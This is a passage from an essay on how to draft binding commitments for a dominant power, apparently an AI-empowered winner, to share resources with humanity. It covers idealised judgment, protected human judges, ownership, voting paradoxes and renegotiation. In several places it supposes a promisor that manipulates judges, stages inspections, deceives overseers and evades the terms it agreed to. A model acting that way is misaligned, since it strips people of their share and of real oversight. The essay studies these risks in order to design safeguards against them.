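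Carlsmith also questions whether an idealised judgment should include only humans' wishes, as Yudkowsky proposes. If people already share the world with AIs that have moral status and different values, Carlsmith thinks those AIs should plausibly have a say too. Excluding AIs for having different values would justify excluding many humans as well. A drafter who accepts this argument would have to prevent the promisor from building a trillion contented AIs and counting their votes.

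In other work, Carlsmith has raised the more basic doubt that there may be no single idealised version of a person to consult, because different ways of adding knowledge and reflection could produce people who want different things. Someone then has to choose between them, and a promisor would choose the version that would settle for the least.

### Judges the promisor has never met

A drafter could leave the decision to real people whom the promisor has not been able to influence. Courts have long accepted outside judges. In *Church v. Shanklin*, an 1892 California case, the parties to a contract had named two disinterested outsiders to decide whether a title was valid. The court held that their conclusion was final if they had used their best judgment in good faith. It refused to substitute its own opinion because that would have meant making a new contract for the parties.

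A sharing commitment could use a protected group in a similar way. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate what all the promisees would say to within about 3 percentage points, and 1,000 people are much easier to guard than 8 billion. But each member would represent about 8 million people, so the promisor would have far more reason to corrupt any one of them.

These judges also have to learn what the promisor has delivered. If they spend their lives in a sealed valley, they will be uninfluenced but won't know about the performance. If they rely on inspectors, they can be no better informed than the inspectors are, and if they go to see for themselves, the promisor can stage the visit. Living among the other promisees for a few years would show them more, but it would also expose them to the same influences as everyone else. A drafter could limit this exposure by treating them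 like a jury, with a new group leaving the valley each year to inspect the performance, vote once and retire.

Another option is to consult the views people held before any AI influence. The arbiters could study old surveys, laws and diaries, or question a language model trained only on text written before a certain date. Living people with no exposure to AI are becoming harder to find because so many already use chatbots.

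People from the past can also be wrong in ways that their descendants have outgrown. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's wishes partly to avoid acting like ancient Greeks who imposed values on the future that they themselves would not have endorsed with more understanding. A group from the past might readily notice what people had lost but fail to recognise moral progress. Letting the group delay a change and publish its reasons would be safer than giving it a permanent veto.

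### Handing over the power station

The promisees could also express their judgment in how they use what they own. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. If listing every right one wants over an asset would cost too much, it may be better to buy the asset. In their example, a publisher has a contract for a set number of copies of a book and then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover extra copies, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print them.

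In Hart's example, the power plant could have avoided hold-up by buying the mine in advance. It would not have needed to predict that ash would become a problem, because it could have told the manager which coal to dig. Ownership would give promisees the same freedom. A promise of "enough electricity for a good life" lets the promisor decide what is enough, but promisees who own the power station can decide for themselves. A breach would also be easier to notice, since the promisor would have to take the station from them rather than just deliver too little.

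Ownership is worth much less if the owners can't run what they own. Hart notes that buying a mine would not help much if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge salary. Suppose an advanced power station produces 100 units a year. If only the promisor's AI can run it, the promisor can charge 99 of them. If the promisees' own engineers could get 60 units out of it, the promisor could charge at most 40, because the promisees could refuse and still have 60. An older station that produced 50 units without the promisor's help would be worth far more to the promisees than an advanced one that left them with 1.

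Hart also points out that a manager has less reason to improve a mine that someone else owns, because the owner can take part of the gain. The promisor would have little reason to improve assets it had given away, so the promisees' property might fall further behind the promisor's every year. The theory assumes that both sides can later see what the contract left out, but promisees might not notice a valuable new use for their land until the promisor had bought it cheaply.

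Grossman and Hart define ownership as all the rights that the owner has not given away and that nobody has taken by force. A promisor might have enough force to take whatever it liked, or to take part of an asset and leave the rest. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that such theories implicitly assume perfect enforcement, although assets have many attributes that other people can capture. For example, the promisor could leave people their farmland but shade it from the Sun.

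Economists have also challenged the theory itself. According to VoxEU, an economics website, Hart moved away from it because of Maskin and Tirole's argument. If a procedure can do everything a complete contract could, it is unclear why ownership should matter. That objection is weaker here, because their procedure needs an enforcer that the promisor can't defy. Ownership needs enforcement too, but promisees can use what they already hold without waiting for anyone to deliver it.

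### Defining "informed" and "uninfluenced"

All these arrangements still have terms that someone must interpret.

| Version | What the drafter still has to define | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present consent | What voters must know, and which influences spoil a vote | Observers can check the ballot, but not everything that shaped opinions |
| Idealised judgment | What knowledge and reflection to add, and how to combine the results | Nobody can check it directly |
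| Protected judges | Who they are, who informs them and how long they stay apart | Guards and inspectors can check part of it |
| Ownership | Which assets people receive, and what counts as taking them back | The owners can check much of it by using them |

The same problem recurs in defining "informed". A promisee considering becoming digital may give one answer immediately, another after an hour with her friends and a third after ten years of study. Letting her decide when she is informed doesn't solve this, because the promisor might have influenced that judgment too. It would also have to be informed and uninfluenced, and so would the judgment about whether it is. Asking what would make her wiser doesn't help much either, because people disagree about that, with some recommending a university and others a church.

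One participant in the debate between Christiano and Soares did not see this as a problem. They argued that someone who cares about another person's preferences can also care about how that person would want to reflect on them, because that is also a preference. This seems right for a friend, who can ask and then adjust, but a promisor that wants to give up less can influence the promisee's judgment at each further level.

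Doctors face a smaller version of this problem. Nobody can prove that a patient fully understands an operation, so hospitals rely on evidence that someone explained the main risks and that the patient agreed. A sharing commitment could similarly count promisees as informed if they had spent a year with advisers whom the promisor neither chose nor paid, and as uninfluenced if the promisor had sent them no messages in that year and had never altered their minds. The promisor could still exploit gaps in these definitions, such as by running a ten-year campaign that ended just before the year began.

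A judgment clause leaves the drafter with much less to specify than a full description of a good future. Marklund and colleagues' theorem suggests that an objective that scores only outcomes could need millions of bits of information about what people want. Under a judgment clause, people supply that information as each offer arrives, so the drafter doesn't have to write it down in advance. The remaining terms concern familiar things, such as who paid an adviser, rather than technologies that nobody has invented.

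Checking whether a promisor has influenced the judges is only partly easier than checking whether it has met a welfare floor. Inspectors can count messages and examine bank accounts, but they can't rule out forms of influence that they don't know how to detect. Mistakes also have wider consequences than they do with a welfare floor. A floor that omits friendship still protects people through its other items, whereas a promisor that controls the judges can win approval for anything.

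A drafter should therefore add the judgment clause to the welfare floor and the fixed share, not replace them with it. The safeguards would not be fully independent, though, because a promisor able to deceive the judges might also be good at evading the listed terms.

### When the promisees disagree

Eight billion people will never agree unanimously. If only one in a million refused every offer, 8,000 people would still refuse. Forethought notes that when a collective deal needs everyone's agreement, anyone can hold out for better terms. A majority vote avoids this but allows the promisor to please 51 percent of people and neglect the rest.

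If the share can be divided, each promisee can judge their own part, and one person's refusal doesn't have to affect anyone else's part. But everyone shares one atmosphere, and neighbours can't easily choose different rules about dangerous technologies. People have to decide some things together, which gives an advantage to whoever arranges the votes.

Suppose the promisees have to choose between land, energy and computers. A third rank the options in that order. Another third prefer energy, then computers, then land, and the rest prefer computers, then land, then energy. Two-thirds therefore prefer land to energy, two-thirds prefer energy to computers and two-thirds prefer computers to land. If the promisor would lose least by giving up land, it can hold the first vote between energy and computers. Energy wins that vote and then loses to land. A different order could make either of the others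 win, so the trustee should control the agenda or draw the order by lot.

Idealisation might reduce disagreement, but it's not clear by how much. In *Coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI looks for wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". A promisor could read this as permission to decide for itself wherever people's idealised wishes diverge. Carlsmith thinks different humans might well end up with quite different values after reflection. He looks instead to a liberal society, whose members can disagree about what is best as long as they respect one another's boundaries. A sharing commitment can follow this approach by dividing the resources that can be divided and leaving only the rest to common decisions.

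### Changing the terms once somebody has won

Promisees may want to change the terms as they learn more, but they will then be negotiating with a much stronger party and will have almost nothing to offer it. Forethought points out that a deal with a fixed term of twenty years could also unravel early, because each side may race to enter the next negotiation from the strongest position when both know that the deal will soon expire.

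Keeping the old terms in force until the promisees accept new ones gives them a veto, but the promisor can still pressure them without breaching the commitment. For example, it might supply medicines that the commitment doesn't require, then after some years threaten to stop unless the promisees accept a smaller share. One safeguard is to have every change lapse after ten years unless the promisees renew it. They could then return to the original terms without the promisor's agreement, though the promisor could repeat the threat at each renewal.

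The parties may also want a way to void a deal that was unwise from the start. Forethought distinguishes a mistake that someone could have recognised at the time from regret about how things turned out. A winner that regrets promising one percent is like an insurer that regrets having to pay a claim, because it understood the risk when it signed. A promisee who sold her share for a month's food because nobody had told her what the share could buy has a much better case. Courts can already undo contracts made under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but usually not for poor judgment alone. Forethought thinks future rules could go further, with AI helping to weigh such claims.

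Voiding comes too late for someone whose share has already been spent, so Forethought also considers limiting how much people can give up, such as by barring anyone from staking more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. The limit would have to apply to a person's original share. If it applied separately to each sale, someone could sell a tenth of what they had left 22 times and end up with less than a tenth of their original share.

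With these protections, the judgment clause might read:

> The promisor shall transfer the share to the trustee when it is due, and the promisees shall own it. Within two years, any promisee may reject what they received, after taking advice from people whom the promisor neither chose nor paid. The trustee shall then choose a replacement of equal size from the promisor's other assets. Changes to these terms shall lapse after ten years unless the promisees renew them. No promisee may give up more than a tenth of their original share.

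A promisor that delivered cold gas under this clause could lose something it valued much more, because the trustee would choose the replacement. The promisor would do better to offer something people wanted, unless it could persuade them to want the gas.
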